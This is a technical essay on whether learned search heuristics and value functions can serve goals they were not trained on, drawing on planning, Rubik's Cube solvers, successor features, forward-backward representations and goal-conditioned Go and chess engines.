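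Betz and Helmert (2009) summarise the same analysis as showing that $h^+$ generally outperforms pattern databases on typical domains as problems become very large. So a heuristic that accepts any goal can beat a table computed in advance for one goal, which one would not expect from Shah's view. However, the comparison favours relaxation because it uses exact $h^+$ values, which generally take too much computation for practical planners.

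An accurate heuristic doesn't always make search fast when the plan has to be the shortest possible. Helmert and Röger proved in *How Good Is Almost Perfect?* that in several common domains A* must examine exponentially many states even if its heuristic is never off by more than a small constant. One of them is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. Suppose there are 20 balls and the heuristic is always one step too low. The robot can move the balls in any order, so any even-sized set of balls could be the ones delivered so far. A* has to examine all these possibilities before it can be sure that no plan is shorter, which means more than 524,000 states. With 40 balls, it has to examine about 550 billion.

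Making the heuristic more specific to the goal wouldn't solve this problem unless it became exact. The workshop version, *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, adds that in domains where finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, no fast heuristic can be this accurate unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Gripper is easy if any plan will do. It is in one of the easiest groups in Hoffmann's classification, because the robot can keep moving balls and the planner doesn't have to prove that the order is the best.

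These results support Wentworth for problems with known rules, no opponent and a goal that consists of facts to make true. They don't carry over to chess, where a player can't choose the opponent's moves. Delete relaxation also relies on preconditions and goals that require facts to be true, whereas checkmate requires that no safe reply exists. In a relaxed chess game, captured pieces would also stay on the board.

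A looser relaxation would still give a first heuristic for the game in which a king has to cross the board. This relaxation ignores the opponent and every other piece, so the king needs one move for each remaining row, and a program could compare the two kings' distances as soon as it learned the new rules. But a program that relied on this comparison alone would move its king into capture. It would have to learn from play, or from a programmer, how much safety to give up for a step forward, and Shah and Xu expect this kind of knowledge to be specific to the goal.

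The planning results also can't show what training would produce, because people designed the relaxation methods to take the goal as an input. A network trained on one objective has no such input unless its designers add one. The recursion argument gives a reason a search might develop one anyway, but neither Wentworth nor Shah pointed to a trained system in which this had happened.

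## Can a learned heuristic serve goals it was not trained on?

A network trained for one goal can serve other goals without retraining if a program can restate each new problem as a problem about the old goal. This works for Rubik's Cube and a few similar puzzles. For other problems, designers can make the goal an input and train the network on many goals. The network can then work for new goals if they are of the same kind as the training goals.

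### A heuristic for one goal

The Rubik's Cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, and the ordinary puzzle has one goal, the solved cube. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepCubeA, a system with a network trained to estimate how many quarter turns a position is from solved.

The training positions come from applying up to 30 random turns to a solved cube. For each position $s$, the program tries all 12 quarter turns and computes a target for the network:

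$$J'(s) = \min_a \big[1 + J(A(s,a))\big]$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the position reached from $s$ by turn $a$, and $J$ is the current estimate, which the program fixes at 0 for the solved cube. If the lowest of the estimates for the 12 positions one turn away is 3.4, the target is 4.4. As in AlphaZero's training, the estimates become reliable first near the goal and then farther from it. Training took 36 hours and used 10 billion positions.

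To solve a cube, DeepCubeA runs a variant of A* that picks the positions with the lowest

$$f(n) = 0.6\,g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of turns so far and $h(n)$ is the network's estimate. The weight of 0.6 makes the search favour positions that seem close to the goal. A position reached in 10 turns with an estimate of 9 scores 15, and it beats one reached in 4 turns with an estimate of 13, which scores 15.4. Plain A* would prefer the second, by 17 to 19. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Its other solutions were two or four turns too long.

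The goal test is still a separate piece of code, but the network's only input is the position. If a programmer changed the test to accept a checkerboard pattern and left the network unchanged, the search would head for the solved cube and spread out from there. In the route finder, estimates for the wrong city only delayed the search, but here the search could take too long to be useful. At DeepCubeA's speed of about 290,000 positions a second, examining every position would take nearly five million years.

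Newer solvers are much better but still train for one goal. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, dropped the target formula. Their network predicts how many random turns produced a position, so the goal enters training only as the starting point of the scrambles. The prediction tends to exceed the true distance, because random turns partly undo one another, but the search only needs it to rank positions by distance. With a search that kept the best 16.8 million positions at each step, one network found a shortest solution for 97.3% of DeepCubeA's test cubes. Taking the best answer from 26 networks raised this to 98.4%, according to the paper's results table, although its text gives 97.6%. The method also solved the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes, a first for a learned solver. According to *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative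 Flow Networks* (2026), solvers based on pattern databases do not yet scale to the 4×4×4 cube.

### Renaming the pieces

In a toy puzzle, three tiles sit in a row and a move swaps two neighbours. The tiles read BCA and the goal is CAB, but the only available heuristic measures the distance to ABC. We can still use it by renaming the tiles so that the goal reads ABC: C becomes A, A becomes B, and B becomes C. The current row then reads CAB. Swapping the first two tiles and then the last two turns CAB into ABC. The same two swaps turn BCA into CAB, because moves act on positions in the row, whatever the tiles are called.

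The cube works the same way. *Diffusion Models for Cayley Graphs* (2025) treats each position as the product of the turns that lead to it from the solved cube. A link joins position $g$ to position $ga$ for every turn $a$. If a sequence of turns leads from $s$ to a goal $g$, we can multiply both sides by $g^{-1}$, which undoes $g$:

$$s\,a_1 a_2\cdots a_m = g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g^{-1}s\,a_1 a_2\cdots a_m = e$$

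Here $e$ is the solved cube, so the distance from $s$ to $g$ equals the distance from $g^{-1}s$ to the solved cube. *CayleyPy RL* (Chervov, Obozov and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to reduce every pathfinding problem on such a graph to finding a path to one fixed element.

The same DeepCubeA network can be used to reach any fully specified position. A program would start with a solved cube, apply the inverse of the turns that produce the goal, and then apply the turns that produce the current position. DeepCubeA's solution to the resulting cube would also lead from the current position to the goal. If the current position is random, the resulting one is too, so DeepCubeA should do as well as it does on ordinary scrambles.

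The old objective is still built into the network. The program retargets the system by translating the problem, without changing the network or finding a goal inside it.

### When renaming fails

Suppose the goal is only to make one face white, with the rest of the cube in any arrangement. About 963 billion positions qualify. The distance to this goal is the distance to the nearest of them:

$$h(s,G) = \min_{g \in G} h(g^{-1}s)$$

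The program would need a separate renaming and estimate for every position in the set $G$. At DeepCubeA's speed, scoring a single position would take about 38 days, and DeepCubeA typically examines millions of positions to solve one cube. Sometimes the user can't list the positions in $G$, because the goal is defined by properties that no known position has.

Renaming also requires the moves to work the same way in every position. On the cube, all 12 turns are always available. In the 15 puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a 4-by-4 frame with one gap, there are two moves when the gap is in a corner and four when it is in the middle. Renaming the tiles therefore works for a new order of tiles with the gap in its usual corner, but not for a goal with the gap in the middle. Within this limit, renaming should also work for the pattern databases that *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*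 (2011) describes, which a program computes once for each goal state.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto target squares, has even less symmetry. The walls make every part of the warehouse different, and the player can't pull a box back out of a corner. The corridor of eleven cells has a similar problem. Its end cells differ from the others, so one list of distances doesn't work for a prize in any cell. It would if the ends were joined to make a ring.

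### Making the goal an input

*Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) gives the network a second input for the goal. DeepCubeA had already needed something similar for Sokoban, where every level has its own target squares. The new version, DeepCubeAg, accepts partly specified goals.

To make a training example, the program takes a random walk from a random position and lists the facts that hold where the walk ends, such as "red sticker at place 12". It then deletes some of these facts at random and uses the rest as the goal. The goal is always reachable because the walk ended at a position that meets it. The network receives the starting position and the goal, with a special value for each sticker that the goal leaves open. It learns from the same kind of target as DeepCubeA, but estimates $h(s,G)$, the distance from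 $s$ to the nearest position that meets the goal $G$.

The researchers tested it on the usual goals and on 500 random goals for each of three puzzles. They compared it with the classical planner Fast Downward, which ran A* with three heuristics. Each program had 200 seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems each program solved, and each row uses the heuristic that worked best for Fast Downward.

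| Puzzle and goals | DeepCubeA | DeepCubeAg | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, solved position | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube, random goals | – | 99.4% | 33.8% |
| 15 puzzle, usual goal | 100% | 100% | 80.8% |
| 15 puzzle, random goals | – | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24 puzzle, usual goal | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 24 puzzle, random goals | – | 99.6% | 26.0% |
| Sokoban, usual targets | 100% | 100% | 100% |

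The random goals were easier on average than the usual ones because some specified only a few facts. Solutions averaged 15.2 turns for random cube goals and 22.0 for the solved cube. The network also had an advantage over Fast Downward, because it used two graphics processors and was trained for a long time on each puzzle. Still, DeepCubeAg reached almost every goal without retraining, whereas DeepCubeA would have needed either more than a day of training for each new goal or, where it applies, the renaming trick.

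Accepting many goals seems to reduce solution quality somewhat. DeepCubeAg found a shortest solution for 35.0% of the test cubes, compared with 60.3% for DeepCubeA, and for 55.2% of the 24 puzzles, compared with 97.0%. It did slightly better on the 15 puzzle, with 100% compared with 99.4%. DeepCubeAg also generated only about a third as many positions as DeepCubeA on the cube and about a twentieth as many on the 24 puzzle, so the smaller search may explain part of the loss. Its cube solutions were about half a turn longer on average, whereas Mark Xu expected a very large gap in efficiency between specialised and retargetable systems.

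DeepCubeAg can take a new goal but not every new objective. For example, it counts a half turn as two moves because it was trained with quarter turns. Many players count a half turn as one move, which lowers the largest possible distance from 26 moves to 20. The network has no input for how many moves a turn counts as, so a player who wanted the fewest moves under that rule would need to train another network.

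### Goals written as rules

A pattern that could appear in many places is awkward to describe by listing stickers, so Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal let the user write the goal as logical rules. An answer set solver proposes a set of facts that satisfies the rules. The system removes any facts that the goal doesn't need, then searches for a position where the rest hold, using DeepCubeAg as the heuristic. If the search fails, the system bans that set and the solver proposes another. If the search reaches a position that still breaks a rule, the solver adds more facts and the search continues.

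One test goal was a cross on all six faces, each in the colour of its centre. About 44 million positions qualify, including the solved cube. The system reached the goal from all 100 starting positions, in an average of 13.1 turns, compared with 24.4 when the rules described the solved cube. The network had evidently learned to estimate the distance to the nearest qualifying position, even though nobody had identified that position in advance.

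A harder goal was to make a "cup" pattern on four faces. The system succeeded every time, but the solver had to propose an average of 42.5 sets of facts, and the searches took over six minutes per problem, compared with about two seconds for the crosses. Many of the proposed sets may have described impossible cubes. The slow part was therefore turning the user's description into a goal the network could use.

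One new goal in the Sokoban tests was to get all four boxes stuck. Players normally avoid this, because a stuck box that isn't on a target ruins the level. DeepCubeAg achieved the goal from all 100 starting positions, whereas the networks that Soemers and colleagues moved between ordinary and reversed Hex lost every game at first. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Sokoban has no opponent. DeepCubeAg also had an advantage in training. The random walks that produced its training goals probably often ended with boxes against walls and in corners, so stuck boxes would have been common among those goals.

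The success rates for two other Sokoban goals were 88% and 77%. The researchers suspect that the remaining starting positions left too little room to reach the goal. The network can't rule out such cases by itself, since all its training goals were reachable.

Current software takes the goal as a standard input. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a package that trains a heuristic $h(s,g)$ for any puzzle or planning problem a user can program. If a training search misses its goal, the package can pick one of the deepest positions the search reached and make a new goal from it, so every search supplies an example of a goal it reached. The paper gives no performance results.

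### Heuristics that read the problem as a graph

DeepCubeAg takes an input of exactly 54 stickers, so it can't be used on a larger puzzle. Planning problems vary in size, and one delivery problem may have two parcels while another has two hundred. Researchers therefore turn each problem into a graph, which can have any number of nodes, and train a function that works on graphs.

*Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) describes a method whose two main steps are to turn the problem into a graph and then turn the graph into a list of numbers. The following simplified version uses the three towns, with the truck in A and the parcel in B.

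1. Make a node for each object (three towns, a truck and a parcel), each true fact ("truck at A", "parcel at B" and the two roads) and each unmet goal ("parcel at C"). Link every fact and goal to the objects it mentions.
2. Give each node a label, called a colour, for its type, such as "town", "road" or "unmet goal".
3. Replace each node's colour with a new one that combines its old colour with those of its neighbours. Town C becomes "town linked to a road and an unmet goal". Repeat this a few times.
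4. Count how many nodes had each colour in each round. These counts are the features.
5. Multiply each count by a learned weight and add up the results to get the heuristic estimate.

If the goal changes to "parcel at A", the link from the goal node moves from town C to town A. The initial counts stay the same, but after one round, C is just "town linked to a road" and A has a new colour. The goal therefore affects the estimate without any change to the weights.

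The weights belong to kinds of nodes, not to particular parcels, so the same function works on larger problems. Suppose all the parcels start in B and have to go to C. Moving two parcels takes 6 actions and moving three takes 8. A weight of 2 for each unmet goal, plus a constant of 2, fits both cases. For ten parcels, this formula correctly gives 22.

The method has limits that delete relaxation doesn't. Each round passes information along one link, and neighbouring towns are two links apart because the road between them has its own node. After four rounds, a town's colour depends only on towns up to two stops away by road. In a row of 20 towns with the truck and parcel in the first, the features are identical whether the parcel has to go to town 10 or town 11. The method therefore gives both goals the same estimate, while the FF heuristic would count the extra drive.

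### Larger problems and unfamiliar domains

Researchers usually test these heuristics by training them on small problems from a domain and then running them on larger ones. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023) introduced GOOSE, a planner that uses graph neural networks. GOOSE solved significantly larger problems than those in its training set and beat the FF heuristic in several domains, though not overall.

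Its successor, WL-GOOSE, replaced the neural networks with the colour counts and simpler learning methods. *Return to Tradition* (2024) tests it on problems from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and reports that its heuristics were the first learned ones to surpass the FF heuristic. The 2025 study of these features also reports that they compare favourably with both traditional and neural heuristics, partly because they are fast to compute. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists five open challenges for the field.

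These wins are some evidence that learned heuristics can accept new goals, because every competition problem has its own goal. But the goals within a domain usually have the same form. If every training goal puts a parcel in a town, the goal "truck at C" produces colours that never occurred in training and have no learned weights. The additive heuristic still gives the correct cost of 2 for that goal. The competition results also mix new goals with new starting states and larger sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of a new goal on performance.

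A completely new domain is harder still. WL-GOOSE learns a separate heuristic for each domain because its colours refer to that domain's facts. An earlier system, STRIPS-HGN, could move between domains because its input had the same form in all of them. *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (2019) describes this input as the structure of the delete-relaxed problem, which connects each action's preconditions to the facts that the action adds. A neural network passed information along these connections several times and then produced a heuristic estimate.

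In domains it was not trained on, STRIPS-HGN did worse than networks trained on those domains directly. Its heuristics were competitive with the maximum and additive heuristics in the number of states A* expanded, but not in computing time. A learned heuristic can therefore carry over to unfamiliar actions and goals, with some loss of performance. Much of this generality came from the input people chose for the network, which already showed how each action could contribute to the goal.

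### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can write a heuristic as ordinary code instead of storing it in a network's parameters. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) does this in Python for planning domains, and *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) does it in Rust and includes problems with numerical quantities. The model writes the heuristic before planning starts, so the standard search program that uses it doesn't have to call the model at every step. The results matched leading numerical planners in many cases.

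For the delivery domain, such code might look up each parcel's destination and add 2 for a parcel that still needs loading and unloading, or 1 for a parcel already in the truck. This works for any parcel destinations, because the code reads them from the problem. But it would return 0 for the goal "truck at C", just as if the truck had already arrived, because it was written only for parcel goals.

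This gap is visible in the code, unlike a gap in a trained network. The Rust study counts the ability to inspect, debug and test the code as an advantage. A programmer could find where the heuristic reads the goal and add a term for the truck's remaining drives.

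## Can a value function be built so that its objective can be changed?

A classical planner reads its goal from the problem description, so the same heuristic code works for every goal the description can express. Designers can also make the objective changeable in a value function that learns from rewards. One way is to have the function predict which states the agent will visit, or how a game will end, and assign rewards to those states or endings afterwards. Another is to make the goal an input and train the function on many goals.

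### Counting visits and attaching the rewards later

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, the record of expected future visits that people seem to use when rewards change. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) generalised it to *successor features*, which can count anything the designers choose. For an animal, the features $\phi$ of a step might be the food and water it gets, and the weights $w$ how much it currently wants each. The reward for the step is $\phi^\top w$, the sum of each feature times its weight.

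If every reward has this form, the value of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ splits into two parts:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\,\phi_t^\top w\Big]=\psi^\pi(s)^\top w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum. What remains, $\psi$, is the expected discounted total of each feature. It depends on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the weights. A program can learn $\psi$ just as it learns a value function, with each feature taking the place of the reward. When the objective changes, the program multiplies the old $\psi$ by the new weights $w$ to get new values immediately. If the new weights aren't given, it can estimate them from a sample of rewards by ordinary regression.

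The catch is that these are the values of the old policy. In the corridor of eleven cells, where the prize moved from cell 10 to cell 0, let the two features be arrival at cell 0 and arrival at cell 10. The trained agent always walks right, so

$$\psi(s)=\big(0,\;0.9^{\,10-s}\big)$$

With the old weights, $(0,1)$, this gives the old value function, and with the new weights, $(1,0)$, it gives zero in every cell from 1 to 9. The zeros are correct, since an agent that keeps walking right will never collect the new prize. But the best policy is worth 0.656 from cell 4, and the zeros give no information about how to find it.

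The agent could compare single steps, assuming that it returns to the old policy afterwards. It would then step left from cell 1, where one step earns the prize, but in every other cell its options would score the same. With look-ahead, it does as well as the agent that scored every leaf as zero, and so better than the one that kept the old value function.

Suppose the agent had stepped left or right at random during training. Its expected discounted arrivals at cell 0 would then be 0.154 from cell 4, 0.096 from cell 5 and 0.059 from cell 6. These values are far lower than the best policy's, but they still rise towards cell 0, so an agent that always moved to the neighbouring cell with the higher value would reach the new prize from any cell between 1 and 9. Successor features learned from random movement can therefore be easier to retarget than those learned from a skilled policy. In a large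 world, though, an agent moving at random would hardly ever reach a distant goal. Even in the corridor, each extra cell of distance cuts the value by more than a third, so the values would soon be too small for a network to distinguish.

### Choosing among several old policies

An agent that has learned several tasks can store a $\psi$ for each of its policies. Barreto and colleagues combine them by *generalized policy improvement*. In each state, the agent values every action under every old policy with the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the list:

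$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose the corridor agent has learned to walk right to cell 10 and, in a separate task, left to cell 0. In a new task, reaching cell 0 gives a reward of 0.8, reaching cell 10 gives 1, and either ends the episode. From cell 4, walking left is worth $0.8\times0.9^4=0.525$ and walking right is worth $0.9^6=0.531$, so the agent goes right. From cell 3, left is worth 0.583 and right 0.478, so it goes left. Choosing the better direction in each cell gives the best possible policy without further learning, although neither old policy is best everywhere.

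Barreto and colleagues prove that if every stored value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the combined policy is never worse than the best old policy by more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. With exact values, it is never worse. But all the old policies may be useless for the new task, in which case the guarantee is weak. For example, an agent that had only ever walked right would be guaranteed a value of at least zero.

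A second theorem compares the result with the best policy for the new task. It limits the loss to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list on any step and $w_j$ are the weights of the old tasks. So an agent should do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved. In the corridor with two prizes, the nearest old weights are $(0,1)$, at a distance of 0.8 from the new $(0.8,1)$. The bound then allows a loss of 16, when no policy can earn more than 0.9 and the actual loss is zero. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the new weights would have to be within 0.005 of an old set. The theorem supports the intuition, but it says little about any task that is noticeably new.

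The experiments are more encouraging. In one, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and picked up three kinds of objects on the way. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, which made a sequence of 250 tasks. The agent earned more than twice as much reward as a rival method that also reused old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. All three kept learning during each task, so their scores reflect both quick adaptation and further training.

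In the other experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also improved at reaching the other 8. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets. The designers already knew which new goals the arm would face and had it track them. Barreto and several of the same colleagues later showed, in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), that some guarantee is possible even when no choice of weights reproduces the new reward exactly. But an agent that has never counted anything related to the new reward may still get little help from its old counts.

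### Learning the features and the policies together

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) tried to remove both limits: the need to choose features by hand and the dependence on a few old policies. Their *forward-backward representation* trains a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for every list of numbers $z$, before anyone sets a reward.

The method uses two networks. The forward network, $F(s,a,z)$, summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The backward network, $B(s',a')$, summarises how an agent gets to state $s'$ and takes action $a'$ there. Training adjusts both networks until the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to $(s',a')$, relative to how common that pair is in the training data. Each policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top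 z$.

When somebody finally supplies a reward $r$, the program averages over its stored experience to get

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s',a')\,B(s',a')\big]$$

and follows the policy $\pi_{z_r}$. Adding up the reward over all the visits that $F$ and $B$ predict shows that the value of an action under this policy is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. That is the same quantity the policy maximises when it chooses an action. A policy that already picks the best action by its own values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is optimal for $r$. The corridor agent who always walked right had no record of any other behaviour. Here, the new reward selects a different policy, one that walks left, and the networks have already learned where that policy leads.

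The program can reach a single target by setting $z$ to that target's $B$. To avoid some states on the way, it subtracts a multiple of their $B$ from $z$. Touati and Ollivier's agents did this without further training in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

The training is closer to using a huge number of random objectives than to using none, because the program has to try out many values of $z$, and each one amounts to a reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach "pseudo reward-free" for this reason.

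The optimality proof also requires $z$ to have at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. The corridor, with eleven cells and three actions (step left, step right or stay), needs only 33, but a robot whose joints can take any angle would need infinitely many. With fewer numbers, some rewards average out to $z_r=0$, and the agent acts as if there were no reward. Multiplying such a reward by a thousand makes the error a thousand times as large and leaves $z_r$ at zero. Other rewards lose only some detail. In a small maze, agents whose $z$ had 25 numbers often stopped right next to the goal.

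### Results on rewards set after training

Researchers now call agents of this kind *behavioural foundation models*, by analogy with language models that take many tasks as prompts. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes one that controls a simulated human body. It can copy a recorded movement, reach a pose or maximise a reward without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) does the same on a real humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. For poses that this method doesn't reach well, the researchers search for a better $z$ by trial and error, without changing the networks. If the search succeeds, the network already contained a suitable behaviour and the method had failed to select it.

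A likely cause is that programs usually choose $z$ so that the reward it represents matches the real one as closely as possible on average over all states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the best match on average need not select the best policy, since it may get the highest rewards wrong. If one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a $z$ that represents zero reward everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001.

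In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) doubt that forward-backward (FB) training converges. The policies depend on the forward network, which has to predict where those same policies lead, and the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply to this circular dependence. In a toy world with three states and three actions, FB training still had clear errors after 100,000 steps. They also tested a simpler method, one-step FB, which avoids the circularity by learning only where the policy that collected the data leads, then improving on that policy once the reward is given. Its errors in the toy world nearly vanished within 40,000 steps, although it had an easier target to learn.

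They also compared the methods on ten sets of simulated robot tasks, using rewards the agents had not trained on. The table gives average scores for five of these sets. The first three rows are total rewards, and the last two are success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
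| Four-legged walker | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

One-step FB averaged about 1.4 times the score of the original method over all ten sets, but no method scored best on every set. Both one-step FB and the original did poorly at moving a cube to a given place, where the agent earns a reward only at the goal. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such a reward suits one-step FB poorly because it gives the program only one $B$ to use, and some of the better methods learn a distance to the goal directly.

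One-step FB resembles the corridor agent that learned from a random walk. It does well if the data cover the world broadly, but its developers accept that a single improvement may not be enough to find the best policy. The original FB method also depends on its data. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it performs worse on small datasets that lack variety.

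The agent also needs information about the reward. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that current methods assume a ready-made set of states labelled with their rewards. If the reward is a person's approval, no such set exists, and the agent has to act to find out what earns approval. Bagot proposes using the agent's own family of policies for that exploration.

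A reward per step cannot express some objectives, such as spending exactly half the time at each end of the corridor. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the method to such objectives, which can require an agent to act at random.

None of this work involves an opponent. In chess, future positions also depend on the other player, who would change plans too under a new win condition. A forward-backward chess program would need to predict games for every pair of aims, one for each player, and there are many more such pairs than there are aims for a single player.

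### Giving the value function a goal

A more direct design feeds the goal to the network along with the state. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) train a function $V(s,g)$ that estimates the value of state $s$ when the goal is $g$. They turn the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers and learn to combine them into a value. They show that the function can work for goals it never trained on. DeepCubeAg, which takes its goal as a list of stickers, is a later example.

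It works by interpolating between training goals. In the corridor, the correct function is $V(s,g)=0.9^{|s-g|}$. Suppose the agent has trained only on goals in even-numbered cells, and estimates the value for a goal in cell 3 by averaging the values for goals in cells 2 and 4. From cell 7, the estimate is 0.660, close to the correct 0.656. But cell 3 itself gets 0.9, while cells 2 and 4 each get 0.905, so the agent would stop one cell short of the goal, like the blurred agents in the maze. A network with more training goals would do better, but if they were all in the left half of the corridor, it couldn't interpolate for a goal in cell 9, because no training goal would lie beyond it.

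A goal of a different form is harder for an agent to take on than a goal in a new place. Touati and Ollivier argue that an agent trained to reach single states can't head for the nearest of several, reach one while avoiding others, or collect rewards along the way. They are too pessimistic about the first, because in a deterministic world the agent can look up $V(s,g)$ for each target and head for the one with the highest value. No combination of the stored values is enough for the other two, because those values measure how soon the agent will arrive, not what it passes on the way.

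*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) combines this design with successor features. The network takes a description of a task as input and predicts the features that a good policy for that task would collect. The program can then use a new task's weights to calculate the value of those features. This method benefits from any similarity between the tasks' solutions, as $V(s,g)$ does, and also from the tasks all taking place in the same world.

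### Predicting the result and valuing it afterwards

Programs for Go and chess can use a simpler version of the idea, since a finished game has only a few kinds of result. In Go, the player with more points wins, and White receives extra points, called *komi*, because Black moves first. Changing the komi can turn the same final board from a win into a loss, so it changes the objective.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, whose network takes the komi and other rule settings as inputs and predicts the final score as well as the winner. In self-play, the program varied the komi, the rules on repetition and self-capture, and sometimes the board size. KataGo can therefore switch between these rules without retraining, much as $V(s,g)$ can switch between goals.

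Another Go program, SAI, predicts how the chance of winning varies with the komi. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters for each position, which one can write as

$$P(\text{win}\mid k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the player's expected lead in points, $\beta$ is how certain that lead is, and $k$ is any bonus the player receives. For example, one move might lead to a small, safe lead ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=2$) and another to a large, doubtful one ($\alpha=6$, $\beta=0.3$). In an even game ($k=0$), the chances of winning are 98% and 86%, so the program chooses the safe move. If it has to give away six points ($k=-6$), the chances are 0.03% and 50%, so it chooses the riskier move. The network outputs the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each position in both cases.

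*SAI* (2019) reports five games that SAI played in 2019 on a 9-by-9 board against Oh Chimin, a strong Korean amateur. SAI won the first three games as White while its handicap rose from zero to four points. It lost the fourth with a handicap of six, then won the fifth as Black with the same handicap. Five games against one player are little evidence of strength, but SAI played competently under several win conditions with one network.

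Chess has draws. AlphaZero counts a draw as half a win and predicts one number, so a position with 10% wins and 90% draws looks the same as one with 55% wins and 45% losses. Leela Chess Zero did the same until July 2019, when, according to Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), its networks began to predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. The search can then decide what each is worth:

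$$\text{score}=P(\text{win})+d\,P(\text{draw})$$

with $d=\tfrac12$ in ordinary chess. In an "Armageddon" game, Black wins the match if the game is drawn, so for White $d$ is 0. Suppose White has two moves.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Score, draw worth ½ | Score, draw worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Attack | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.550 | 0.40 |

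White should trade queens in an ordinary game and attack in an Armageddon game. Attacking becomes the better choice when a draw is worth less than about 0.44. The program applies the new draw value at every leaf and to every drawn game the search reaches, so the look-ahead and the evaluation follow the same objective. In Leela, the user changes one setting, which Lc0's *Engine parameters* calls DrawScore. Leela's scores run from −1 to 1, so a DrawScore of 0 is ordinary chess and −1 is Armageddon.

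Leela also predicts how many moves the game has left. When it is clearly winning, the search can add a bonus of up to 0.03 for a shorter win. The searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues had no such output, and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

### What new weights can't change

The draw setting disappointed its developers. Lc0 (2023) reports that it had little effect on which openings Leela chose. This was partly because White seldom beats a strong modern engine from the starting position, whatever value the setting gives a draw.

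The predictions also depend on the old objective. The win, draw and loss probabilities are three successor features that count how the game ends, and they come from games in which both players valued a draw at half a point. Suppose the network gives a position 10% wins, 80% draws and 10% losses because White usually accepts a repetition there. If a draw were worth nothing to White, White would play on and might win 25% of the time, so the 10% estimate would be too low. But Black would then need only a draw and would exchange pieces at every chance, which could make 10% too high. The search corrects this only within the depth it reaches.

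The policy output also still reflects the old objective. A related Leela feature, *contempt*, adjusts the predicted chances as if one player were stronger, so that the search takes more risks against a weak opponent. The Lc0 project advises users to search at least 10,000 positions, because the feature doesn't affect the policy output. The draw setting should need a similarly large search, since it also leaves the policy output unchanged.

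Reweighting the network's outputs does not work for some objectives. If stalemate counts as a win, no value of $d$ is right, because the network groups stalemates with all other draws. It has no output for a king reaching the far edge of the board. Reweighting also fails for the reversed game, in which the player who is checkmated wins. Giving losses a weight of 1 and wins a weight of 0 only flips the sign of the old values, and the reversed game needs different ones.

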